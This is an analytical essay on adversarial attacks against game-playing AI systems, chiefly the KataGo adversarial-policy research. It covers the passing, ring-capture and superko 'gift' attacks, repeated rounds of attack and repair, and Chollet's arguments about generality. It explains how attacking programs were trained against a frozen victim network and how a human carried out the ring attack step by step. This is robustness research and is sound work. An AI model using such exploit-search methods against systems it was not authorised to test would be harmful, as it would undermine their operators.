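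Digital Trends mentions that people also tried to beat AlphaStar at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, in November 2019. The best-known result is poorly sourced. One poster in the TL.net discussion reported that AlphaStar beat Serral, one of the world's best players, 4–1 with both playing Zerg. Another replied that Serral could not use his own equipment or keyboard settings. If these posts are right, the score is a strong result for AlphaStar, but Serral had little chance to find an exploit in five games on unfamiliar equipment.

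DeepMind regarded the StarCraft II challenge as complete once the final version reached Grandmaster level, and it never opened AlphaStar to unlimited public play. The company could have trained new exploiters to raid bases with a transport, as MaNa had, and then invited him to try it again. Without such a test, there is no way to tell whether the later league training removed the weakness or the ladder players never tried such raids.

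## Go: programs trained to beat KataGo

DeepMind used exploiters while AlphaStar was still learning, but it did not report training a new attacker against the finished program. Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the strongest KataGo network of the time, which they left unchanged. They called KataGo the victim and the attacking program the adversary.

Go programs already had some known weaknesses. For example, neural networks often misjudge ladders, which human beginners learn early. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and stones on the far side decide whether it escapes. David Wu, KataGo's creator, added separate code that works out ladders and gives the answer to the network. He also added many variations of one very complicated opening to its training. Wang and colleagues wanted a way to find weaknesses that nobody had noticed.

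### How the adversary learned

The adversary had what the researchers call gray-box access. It could enter any position into KataGo's network and read the output, but could not read or change the numbers inside the network. Anyone who runs a copy of a program has at least this much access. In the games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The attacking program's network was small, using about 1/48 as much computation per position as KataGo's, and it started with random weights. The program played game after game against KataGo and learned only from its own turns. If it had also learned from KataGo's turns, it would have learned to imitate KataGo instead of beat it. It lost almost every game at first, but it could still learn from those games because training included side tasks, such as predicting who would own each point at the end.

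Before each move, the adversary ran a search, usually of 600 visits, that used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The search therefore rated a trap highly if KataGo was likely to fall into it, even if a good reply would defeat it. An ordinary search would reject such a trap, because it assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the program itself would.

When it was the adversary's turn in an imagined line of play, the search followed the move c with the highest value of

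V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions examined after c, p(c) is the probability that the adversary's network gives to c, and α is a constant. N is the number of positions examined so far from that point, and n(c) is the number of those that follow c. Both numbers leave out positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game is over. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours promising moves that the search has rarely examined. When it was KataGo's turn, the search picked a move at random with the probabilities from KataGo's network.

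This models KataGo perfectly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates it when it searches. The researchers also tried a version that ran KataGo's own search for every predicted reply. It found better moves in some positions, but it multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so they mostly used the faster version.

An untrained adversary would learn little from losing every game to a superhuman program, so the researchers started with weaker opponents. In the longer of their two main training runs, the adversary first played a very early KataGo network with no search. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network. After it reached the newest one, the researchers raised KataGo's visits in steps, up to 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games before each increase.

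### The passing attack

Training the first successful adversary took about 20 days of computing on one V100, a chip commonly used for neural networks, or 0.13% of the computing that went into KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. In that setting, KataGo chooses moves directly from its network and is about as strong as a top-100 European player.

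The adversary secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, scattered a few stones in KataGo's area, and passed. KataGo then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo lost on the count. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, explain that the result depends on the scoring rules. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win easily. Computer Go commonly uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a program can apply without such agreement. Under these rules, an empty area belongs to a player only if it borders no stones of the other colour. The scattered stones bordered most of KataGo's empty area, so that part counted for neither player.

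After its last ordinary move, KataGo's network predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, although a single pass would make it lose by 86.

Many Go players were unimpressed. In *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs*, an online discussion of the result, one commenter argued that KataGo was playing as its human users would want. One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under these rules. Wang and colleagues add in their paper that they had switched off the options that make it pass early for people's convenience. Another participant suggested that both sides had a point, since KataGo had trained under the rules but may have seen too few positions where this detail mattered to learn from them.

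The attack also stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits or more, and people normally run it with far more. So the network had a real flaw, but hardly any user would have come across it.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevents KataGo from passing while it has legal moves outside territory it holds securely. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. But the patch also forced KataGo to move when it should have passed, as in a seki, a standoff where whoever moves first loses stones. Another adversary learned to set up such standoffs against the patched version, though it lost to the unpatched one.

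### Capturing a ring of stones

Training a new adversary against the patched KataGo took much longer, about 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo itself. For much of that time the adversary could beat only a KataGo that did not search, by capturing large groups that were about to run out of liberties. A group's liberties are the empty points next to its stones, and a player captures the group by filling the last one. Later the adversary concentrated on ring-shaped groups, and towards the end of training it began to win consistently against a KataGo that searched.

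Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. According to *Game analysis*, the adversary played poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo's estimated chance of winning was over 90%. On move 20 the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. Any good player would have considered this group dead. Elsewhere the adversary kept close to the edges, so KataGo came to dominate the centre.

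KataGo's stones formed a ring around the small group. From move 74, the adversary placed stones around the outside of the ring. This took more than 100 moves, and KataGo often played elsewhere. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found such a move. KataGo missed its last chance and had lost 109 moves later.

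In games like this, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until very late. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when the ring can no longer be saved. The adversary's estimate changes more gradually. The result depends on the capture. In the sample games on the project's web page *Cyclic attack*, the adversary won most games by more than 100 points, but lost by between 127 and 282 when the attack failed.

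The table gives the adversary's results with 600 visits per move against KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 58% to 84%. But in those games KataGo examined more than 16,000 positions for every one the adversary examined, a search that would take over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

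More search helps to some extent. Pelrine picked ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had learned to set deeper traps. In games it won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the gap between KataGo's decisive mistake and the capture averaged 8.4 moves, compared with 6.4 when KataGo searched much less. In five positions that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move when given a billion. KataGo's search relies on the network to decide which lines to follow and to evaluate the resulting positions, so if the network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, the search will tend to neglect the moves that would save it.

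### An adversary that loses to novices

Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference shows what a 97% score would normally mean:

d = 400 × log₁₀(0.97/0.03) ≈ 604.

The adversary should therefore be about 600 points stronger than KataGo with 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with just 512 visits, on a list where the best human had 3,845. That would put the adversary at 5,100 or more, and the best human could expect to beat it about once in 1,400 games.

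Novices can beat the adversary. Tony Wang beat it twice, and the researchers also let the public play it for a month on the online Go server KGS. It played over 2,300 games there and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a novice's level. In these games it still searched as though its opponent were KataGo, which may have made it lose some games it could have won. The researchers doubt that this made much difference, since its attacks did not work well even against some other versions of KataGo.

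The adversary's play also lacks the usual signs of strength. It falls behind almost at once, and giving it more than 600 visits does not help. At one stage of training, it was beating the newest KataGo network, which was playing without search, while its win rate against a much weaker, early network was falling. The early network made many needless defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its groups.

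The novices' wins complete the cycle that Wang and colleagues cite against the spinning-top claim. In the formal version of that claim, Czarnecki and colleagues divide a game's strategies into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A cycle can exist only within a single layer, so the adversary, KataGo, professionals and novices would all have to be in the same layer.

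### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, at settings that should make them superhuman. The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

These rates are low, but a novice should win almost none of these games. In a comment on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang noted that a player who scored 3.5% against the world's best human would rank among the top 250. He added that the adversary won by capturing rings, so the other programs clearly had the same weakness. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. He thought the win rates were low mainly because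 the adversary had never trained against these programs.

Timbers and colleagues were developing a similar attack on AlphaZero at the same time. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strength of that version of AlphaZero was somewhere between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best humans. KataGo with 10 million visits is far stronger than any person in ordinary play.

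People were better than the adversary at using the method on unfamiliar programs. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games (93%) against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was the strongest on KGS at the time and had no connection with the researchers. FAR AI reports that he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

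Pelrine even won after giving JBXKata005 a nine-stone handicap, meaning it had nine stones on the board before he played his first. A top professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent. Gleave and colleagues report that other Go players have since used the method against programs such as Sai and Fine Art.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes the method step by step. The player builds a small group in the program's territory, with barely enough room to survive, and lets the program surround it. Meanwhile, the player loosely encircles the program's surrounding stones, then starts to fill their liberties. The race may look hopeless for the player, but the program tends to play elsewhere instead of fighting for its group. According to the essay, most readers could not do this. Pelrine is a 6-dan amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in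 chess, and the player has to hold enough of the board for the capture to decide the game.

### Three years without discovery

KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited this weakness. In the Arena, by contrast, a team took less than four days to find a strategy that worked repeatedly against OpenAI Five.

The public had a good opportunity to find ways to beat KataGo, because anyone could download it or play it on a server as often as they liked, and it did not learn during these games. Its developers released new networks from time to time, but people could keep using an old one.

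But few users had a reason to try anything like the ring attack, which means giving up most of the board and playing on for 100 moves or more in a position that looks lost. Large rings are also rare in ordinary games. Wu guesses that rings in real danger occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, and one in a top professional game usually makes the news.

The developers' tests were no more likely to find the weakness. They measured KataGo's progress by playing its networks against each other and against programs such as Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, all of which misjudged rings in the same way. Even a test opponent without the flaw would have made little difference to the rating. Suppose large rings appear in one in 1,000 games between equal opponents, and fixing the flaw turns each of those games from a loss into a win. KataGo's score would rise from 50% to 50.1%, a gain of 0.7 Elo points, which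 is too small for any developer to notice.

The researchers succeeded because their attacking program could keep searching for weaknesses. The ring adversary trained on about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo, with a reward for winning by any legal means. Training it would take six years on a single V100 GPU, well beyond what a curious player could do on a home computer. But an earlier version needed only about half as much computing and already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

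### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu gave an explanation in the discussion below the essay. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so counting a long group's liberties requires passing information from stone to stone over many layers. Wu suggested that each stone in effect receives a running total from one neighbour, adds any new liberties and passes the total on.

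This way of counting liberties works for a line or a branching group because the total is complete when it reaches an end. A ring has no end, so if it has eight liberties, the count can go round again and reach 16 or 24, and the network then rates the group as very safe. A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted. That is harder to learn, and the training games had so few large rings that learning it would have helped little.

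The essay's author doubted that this was the full explanation, since KataGo can solve simpler problems where a surrounded group shares liberties with the stones around it. Wu replied that this supported his view. When he edited a position to break the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement consistently disappeared. He was more than 70% confident that the network type and the lack of examples were together the main reason.

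Wang and colleagues found something similar inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. Life and death, liberties and best moves were the same in both. The network's early layers responded similarly to the two positions, but at layer 26 a few of the 256 channels (the separate grids of numbers that each layer produces) differed across the whole board. This confirms that the ring itself has a large effect on the network, but not that the network counts liberties twice.

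A later result weakens the part of Wu's explanation that depends on the type of network. The research team trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, a network that can connect distant points directly, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that it was also vulnerable to the ring attack. Wu had said he had no idea whether such a network would do better. Convolution may still make the mistake more likely, but the lack of examples now looks like the more important cause. Self-play was unlikely to supply those examples, because a copy of KataGo that evaluates a ring as safe would rarely attack it.

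### Access, rarity and the word "superhuman"

The adversary could consult KataGo's network before every move and play a million practice games against a copy that never learned, which no human challenger can do. This matters for judging how hard the weakness was to find, but much less for judging how serious it is, because exploiting it takes no special access. Pelrine needed only records of the adversary's games, and he beat programs that the adversary had never trained against. Someone could train an attack on a free program and then use it on one whose makers keep the network secret.

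Large rings are rare, which is another reason to play the result down. In *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs*, a commenter discussing the passing attack compared KataGo to a driver on a road covered with lifelike dummies of children and a few real children. Driving lessons could prepare people for this, but the time would be better spent on ordinary dangers. Similarly, a network that learned to handle very strange positions might play normal ones slightly worse.

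That argument fails against an opponent who is trying to win, though it is reasonable when KataGo is analysing ordinary games, where it would rarely meet a large ring. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost and found that it had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in all of them. An attacker can therefore make a pattern that occurs in fewer than one game in 1,000 appear in almost every game. The weakness also persisted in later KataGo networks that had practised on such positions, which Tseng and colleagues beat by retraining the attack.

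*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes further and argues that a program should not count as superhuman if a strong amateur can beat it regularly. A commenter objected that a large computer search had found the winning strategy and a person had merely carried it out. The author compared this to chess, where players prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. The commenter replied that if someone found a winning trick by querying a perfect simulation of the world champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times, it would be doubtful who had really beaten him. What mattered to the author was that Pelrine had learned a general idea and had to work out how to apply it in each new position.

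The evidence that KataGo is superhuman is indirect. Wang and colleagues start from ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. They then use games between programs to estimate how much stronger or weaker KataGo is than ELF OpenGo at various settings. This assumes that ratings are transitive, but the adversary is a clear exception. The estimate is probably still right for people who play normal Go, since even without search, KataGo's network is about as good as a weak professional. It is wrong for Pelrine, who would have almost no chance against KataGo in a normal game but wins most of his games with the ring attack.

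## Go: attempts to remove the weakness

Unlike OpenAI Five, KataGo stayed in training after its weakness became known, and David Wu soon began working on a fix. Tseng and colleagues tested his fix and two others by training new adversaries against the modified programs. The new adversaries beat all three, although some of the attacks failed when the program searched more deeply.

Tseng and colleagues considered Go a favourable case for defence. KataGo already played far better than any person, and an attacker could only place stones or pass. A perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit, so the two aims did not conflict in principle. The developers also knew which weakness to remove. The defence is to capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring, which is easy to explain to a novice.

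### Training on ring positions

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games began from positions he had set up by hand to resemble the adversary's games. KataGo plays both sides to the end, and the network learns from the result which group survives. Rings in real danger are so rare in ordinary games that even this small share probably almost doubled KataGo's practice with them. As Go players online found other kinds of ring, Wu added those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

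The original adversary stopped winning against the new networks, but it began to win again after the researchers trained it further against the repaired KataGo. The table gives the results when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The last column compares the computing used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the computing used to train the network it attacked.

| KataGo network | Attack | Attack's win rate | Relative training cost |
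|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original ring attack | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | First retrained version | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained version | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Third retrained version | 75% | 9% |

The attack on the December 2023 network produced almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that Wu's training had left few other shapes that would work. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, and by May the attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained an older adversary against the May network, and it learned to win by building a larger, oblong ring.

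This last attack took 293 more V100 days, under 1% of the computing used to train the network it beat. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training it.

More search made KataGo lose less often but did not remove the weakness. With 65,536 visits, 16 times as many as in the table, the December 2023 network still lost 27% of its games to the attack trained against it, and the May 2024 network lost 56%.

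### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses that did not involve rings. They took a version of the original adversary from before it had learned to capture rings, and trained it against KataGo's December 2023 network. The new adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human level. Training the adversary took 6% as much compute as training the network.

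The attack depends on a rule called positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo adds a stone to one that the adversary could already capture, and the adversary captures both with a single stone. KataGo now needs to capture that stone, but superko forbids this because it would recreate an earlier position. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

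The mistake is strange because KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks every move the rule forbids. KataGo would have gained nothing from the gift even if it could have recaptured. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the training on rings did not cause the weakness.

The gift attack was much more fragile than the ring attack. Its win rate fell steeply once KataGo had more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could carry it out by hand against KataGo without search, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. The gift has to score well enough for KataGo's search to choose it, but searching the same area slightly longer finds the refutation, whereas the danger in a ring attack is much further ahead.

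Wu added these positions to KataGo's training as well. Against the May 2024 network, the gift adversary won none of 200 games.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could add positions only after someone had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate new attacks through iterated adversarial training. They trained KataGo's June 2022 network against the original ring adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds.

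In each defence round, the network played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength. In trial runs, a larger share of games against the adversary often made the network much worse at ordinary Go, while a much smaller share slowed the defence training.

With 256 visits, the network soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it practised against, and it could still beat the earlier ones. The nine defence rounds took 282 V100 days in total, compared with 5,114 for the nine attack rounds.

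The ninth adversary, which was trained last, still won 59% of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including all the earlier rounds, took 26% as much computing as the network's. It also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never played in training. The two networks had trained against different sets of attacks but shared a weakness.

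The researchers then trained two new adversaries that had played none of the intermediate networks. One started from the same early version as the gift adversary, which did not yet capture rings, but it also developed a ring attack. It gets the network to build a large ring held together partly by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap, and it is normally safe because if the opponent plays on one side of the gap, the player can connect on the other. At the end, the adversary threatens to cut one of these joints. The network connects it, which fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The network could have saved the ring by capturing one of several loose stones nearby.

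This adversary was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the network, and it won 81% of its games at 512 visits. The other fresh adversary, which started from the original ring attack, won 91%. At 4,096 visits, however, they won only 4% and 5% respectively, whereas the original attack had won 97% against the unrepaired network. The nine rounds had therefore made a successful attack considerably harder to find.

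The network was not safe at 4,096 visits, where the ninth adversary won most of its games. The fresh adversaries might have improved with more training. Their progress had levelled off, but the original ring adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred V100 days before it suddenly learned to beat deep searches.

The final network was slightly weaker at ordinary Go than the original, losing 66% of games against it, but still played far above human level. The drop in strength gives some support to the worry that practising strange positions makes a program worse at normal ones, although the researchers had also simplified KataGo's usual training settings, which may explain part of it.

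### Changing the type of network

Wu suggested that convolution partly caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of two by two points and connects distant patches directly.

The researchers trained this transformer program from scratch by self-play for 563 V100 GPU-days, a small fraction of the computing used to train KataGo. With 65,536 visits per move, it reached ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other game to Ryan Li, who used the Flying Dagger opening. Wu had added positions from this opening to KataGo's training, but the transformer's training had not included them, and Li stayed ahead for the rest of the game.

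The original ring adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program at 512 visits, without further training. After another 409 V100 days of training it won 78%, even when the program used 65,536 visits, which shows that convolution cannot be the only cause of the weakness. The adversary's full training used more than four times as much compute as the program's, so the result is not evidence that such an attack can be developed from scratch with little compute.

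Tseng and colleagues also built a ring position on an 11 by 11 board, where information has a shorter distance to travel. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the transformer program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program also judged the original position correctly. The researchers leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer might do better on full-sized boards.

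Mixing the two types of network looks more promising. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues compared a network that combined convolutional and transformer layers with a purely convolutional one. Each network played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary's success rate was 70% against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and Wu's repair had also done well until a new adversary was trained against it.

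Their experiment also gives evidence on whether self-play causes the weakness, as Tseng and colleagues suspect. Both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players and had never played themselves, yet the convolutional one lost most of its games to the adversary. It was much weaker than KataGo, so general weakness may explain some of these losses. But large rings are rare in human games too, so a lack of examples could explain the weakness both in networks trained by self-play and in those trained on human games.

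### Cheap defences with narrow protection

All three experiments found successful attacks, nearly all of them ring attacks. The new versions differed in the size of the ring, its place on the board and the shape of the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues expect that a person who could defend against one version could almost certainly defend against them all. The repaired networks had to learn new versions separately, even though they had played thousands of games in which a ring decided the result.

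In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, from a year or two after the original research, Wu gives an example of how this can happen. A group is safe if it has two eyes, which are empty points inside it where the opponent cannot usefully play. Some points, called false eyes, only look like eyes. A point is usually a false eye if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This simple test fails for some groups that form a loop, where two apparently false eyes can keep the whole group alive. Wu says people also get this wrong at first but usually understand it quickly after an explanation. A network needs many examples, and it can still fail when the loop is larger or the surrounding groups have an unusual number of liberties.

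Wu therefore doubts that added positions can solve the problem completely. Tseng and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program against new ones too. Producing that collection is difficult because the attack rounds in their experiment used 18 times as much compute as the defence rounds. A faster way to train adversaries would help defenders, though attackers could use it as well.

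They also suggest training against a population of strategies, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, or letting the program keep learning while people play against it. They did not test either idea.

The repairs made attacks harder for people, at least in some cases. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy the attack on the December 2023 network by hand, with KataGo at 512 visits. He needed only three attempts to beat the same network with the larger-ring version of the attack, at 4,096 visits. He found the transformer program the easiest of the repaired programs to beat with a ring attack, even at 65,536 visits.

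### KataGo in 2026

The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024. Larger, stronger KataGo networks began to come out that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because doing so would have required adapting their software first. In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that KataGo now evaluated the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly, but he still called the problem unsolved.

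KataGo has since changed considerably. Version 1.16.5, released in May 2026, added experimental tools for training transformers, although the playing engine could not yet run them. By early August, transformer networks were available for play, and KaTrain, a free program for playing and studying with KataGo, had moved to version 1.18.1 of the engine. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports much stronger analysis at almost the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

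Fewer misreadings in ordinary games show better average-case performance, but they are weak evidence about rings, which customers' games rarely contain. The transformer program that Tseng and colleagues beat is also a poor comparison, because it was much weaker and had never been trained on ring positions. To find out whether the 2026 networks still have the weakness, someone would have to train a new adversary against them, as the researchers did with the earlier networks.

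### Shin Jin-seo's handicap match

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. He received a two-stone handicap in every game, which PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, does not mention. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), published in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, reports that no professional had previously beaten KataGo in an official game, even with a handicap.

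The time limits favoured Shin as well. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, he had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

Shin lost the first game badly. In the second he chose the Flying Dagger, the opening that had beaten the transformer program, but for a different reason. Its long sequence of moves fills much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He came under pressure in the middle of the game and at one point thought he was losing, but won by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes that game, which had no major fighting, as a contest over territory.

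These accounts describe a player protecting a lead, which is normal strategy in a handicap game. They mention no captured ring, and the margins also suggest there wasn't one, since the original adversary usually won by more than 100 points. The match is therefore evidence about KataGo's strength in normal play, not about the weakness that Wu tried to repair.

Shin's match against KataGo suggests that the program's advantage over the best human, at 20 seconds a move, is worth roughly two stones. According to 信報, Shin began the third game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning. He had lost the first game with the same handicap, so KataGo overcame such a lead against him at least once. Three games are too few to measure the advantage precisely. A player with only a 14% chance of winning each game would still win at least two of three about 5% of the time.

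A margin of two stones is consistent with the program's high rating, because a rating measures how often a player wins, not by how much. Wang and colleagues rated the program some 650 points above the best human, even at 512 visits. By the Elo formula, it should win about 98% of even games, but it can do so by margins smaller than Shin's head start.

The ring attack had produced a far larger swing, since Pelrine won with it even after giving a KataGo-based program nine stones.

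## Whether exploits show a lack of generality

Chollet mentioned the exploits against OpenAI Five while arguing more broadly that beating people at a game is no evidence of generality. Most of that argument is about how programs come to win, and it would hold even if nobody had ever beaten OpenAI Five. Whether a program's defeats show a lack of generality is a separate question.

### Why beating champions proves little

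People learn to play chess well using abilities that also help with other things, so great skill at chess is a sign of general intelligence in a person. Chollet argues that this does not apply to programs, because developers can give a program skill in two other ways.

Developers can make a program better at a game without making it more general, either by building in knowledge or by adding training data. Deep Blue's understanding of chess, for example, came from its developers and consultants. To illustrate the use of training data, Chollet imagines a program with a table that lists situations and a good action for each. In a new situation, the program copies the action listed for the most similar one. With enough entries, it could play any video game well, even though it can hardly generalize at all.

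A match measures only how well a program plays, whatever the source of its skill. A program that beats the world champion may be able to learn many other tasks, or none.

Researchers once hoped that work on chess would teach them about more than chess. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed the abilities people need to play it, including planning, redefining a problem and several kinds of learning. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but in Chollet's view its developers had learned little except how to build a chess machine. He thought the Dota 2 and StarCraft II projects were repeating this pattern.

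The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer managed something difficult, critics said it wasn't thinking. Chollet replies that people who make this complaint confuse intelligence with its products. The engineers who worked out how to make a machine play chess could have applied the same abilities to many other problems, but the machine they built could not solve those problems.

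His imaginary table describes KataGo poorly. With about 250 legal moves per turn, there are roughly 250²⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁸ ways to play the first 20 moves of a Go game, so almost every position KataGo reaches later is new to it. Copying a move from a similar position would often fail, because a single stone can decide whether a group lives. KataGo still plays most of these positions better than any person could. It generalizes very well within Go, which Chollet would call robustness, but this isn't evidence that it could learn anything else.

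### Tests that developers can't prepare for

Chollet calls for tasks that neither the system nor its developers know in advance. Intelligence tests for people have a similar requirement, because a high score means little if someone has practised the questions. A program's developers can do this preparation for it. In the 1960s the researcher Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet argues that in such cases the developer has solved the problems and the program only carries out the solution.

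Adding more tasks doesn't help if the developers know them all. New levels of a familiar game help little if the developers have the software that generates them, because they can produce unlimited practice material.

Chollet suggests a better test, in which a developer trains a program on one game and an independent judge then presents variants the developer has never encountered. The variants would have to change what counts as good play, so that the simplest perfect program for the original game would not play them perfectly. The score would depend on how much practice the program needed to reach a set level. A Dota 2 program might have to learn the similar game League of Legends, or at least some new heroes.

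OpenAI came close to running the easier version of this test when it added heroes to OpenAI Five's training before the match against OG. After several weeks, the program was still below professional level with them. It had averaged about 150 years of play a day over its whole training, and at that rate even three weeks would amount to more than 3,000 years of play. Chollet notes that a strong human player can play a new hero at a high level on the first try. This comparison is better evidence about the program's flexibility than its losses in the Arena, because it measures how well the program adapted to a change in the task.

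Chollet also gives a formula for intelligence. In simplified form, it is the average over many tasks of

value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience).

Value is how much people care about the task, and difficulty is how far the test situations differ from what the system could have prepared for. Priors are the share of a good solution that the system contains before it starts learning. Experience is the amount of useful new information it receives while learning, on the same scale. Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.1 and reach the same skill at the same task, but one needs 0.1 units of experience and the other 0.7. The first scores four times as high, because its priors and experience add up to 0.2 and the second's add up to 0.8. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, but the formula shows why a win rate is not enough, since a win rate measures only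 skill.

### What an exploit can show

An exploit is a failure of worst-case robustness at one task, whereas generality is the range of tasks a system can learn. A system can learn many tasks and still be exploitable at one of them, or it can be robust at one task and learn few others.

A tic-tac-toe program that checks every possible game never loses, so nobody can exploit it, but it cannot do anything else. Bowling and colleagues' nearly perfect poker program is a larger example, since it plays only one form of two-player poker.

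People have general intelligence, but they are easy to exploit. Chess players fall into opening traps, and card players give away their hands. People also have surprising weaknesses in tasks they usually do well. Chollet cites research in which people found nearly the shortest route through a small number of points. When the researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. Someone who could choose the puzzles would easily beat people, but this would not show that they lack general intelligence.

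An exploit is evidence of narrowness only if narrow systems are more likely than general ones to have one. That difference is small in a game as large as Go, where no player is perfect and so every player has some weakness. The existence of an exploit is therefore very weak evidence that a player is narrow.

The details of an exploit can show whether a system failed to generalize. A person who understands liberties can count them around a group of any shape, but what KataGo had learned did not work for groups that formed a ring. The ring attack therefore reveals a failure to generalize, although only from some shapes to others within one game.

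The attack also meets one of Chollet's conditions for a good test, because KataGo's training had not prepared it for the attack and its developers had not anticipated it. But failure on one type of position is weak evidence about flexibility, which concerns performance across a family of related tasks. His other criticism of OpenAI Five, that it could play only a small fraction of the heroes, is more directly relevant to generality than the exploits are.

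### Speed of recovery

Failing to adapt to an exploit is better evidence of a lack of generality than losing to it at first. Suppose an attack wins 93% of games against an unprepared player, as Pelrine's did against one KataGo-based program. Over 100 games, a fixed agent would lose about 93, while a player who found an answer after three losses would return to their usual results for the remaining 97.

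This is close to Chollet's measure, since both depend on how much experience a system needs to cope with something new. It also explains why AlphaStar looked so unintelligent when it kept marching its army home to deal with MaNa's small raids. Kasparov's comeback against Deep Blue in 1996 is an example of human recovery.

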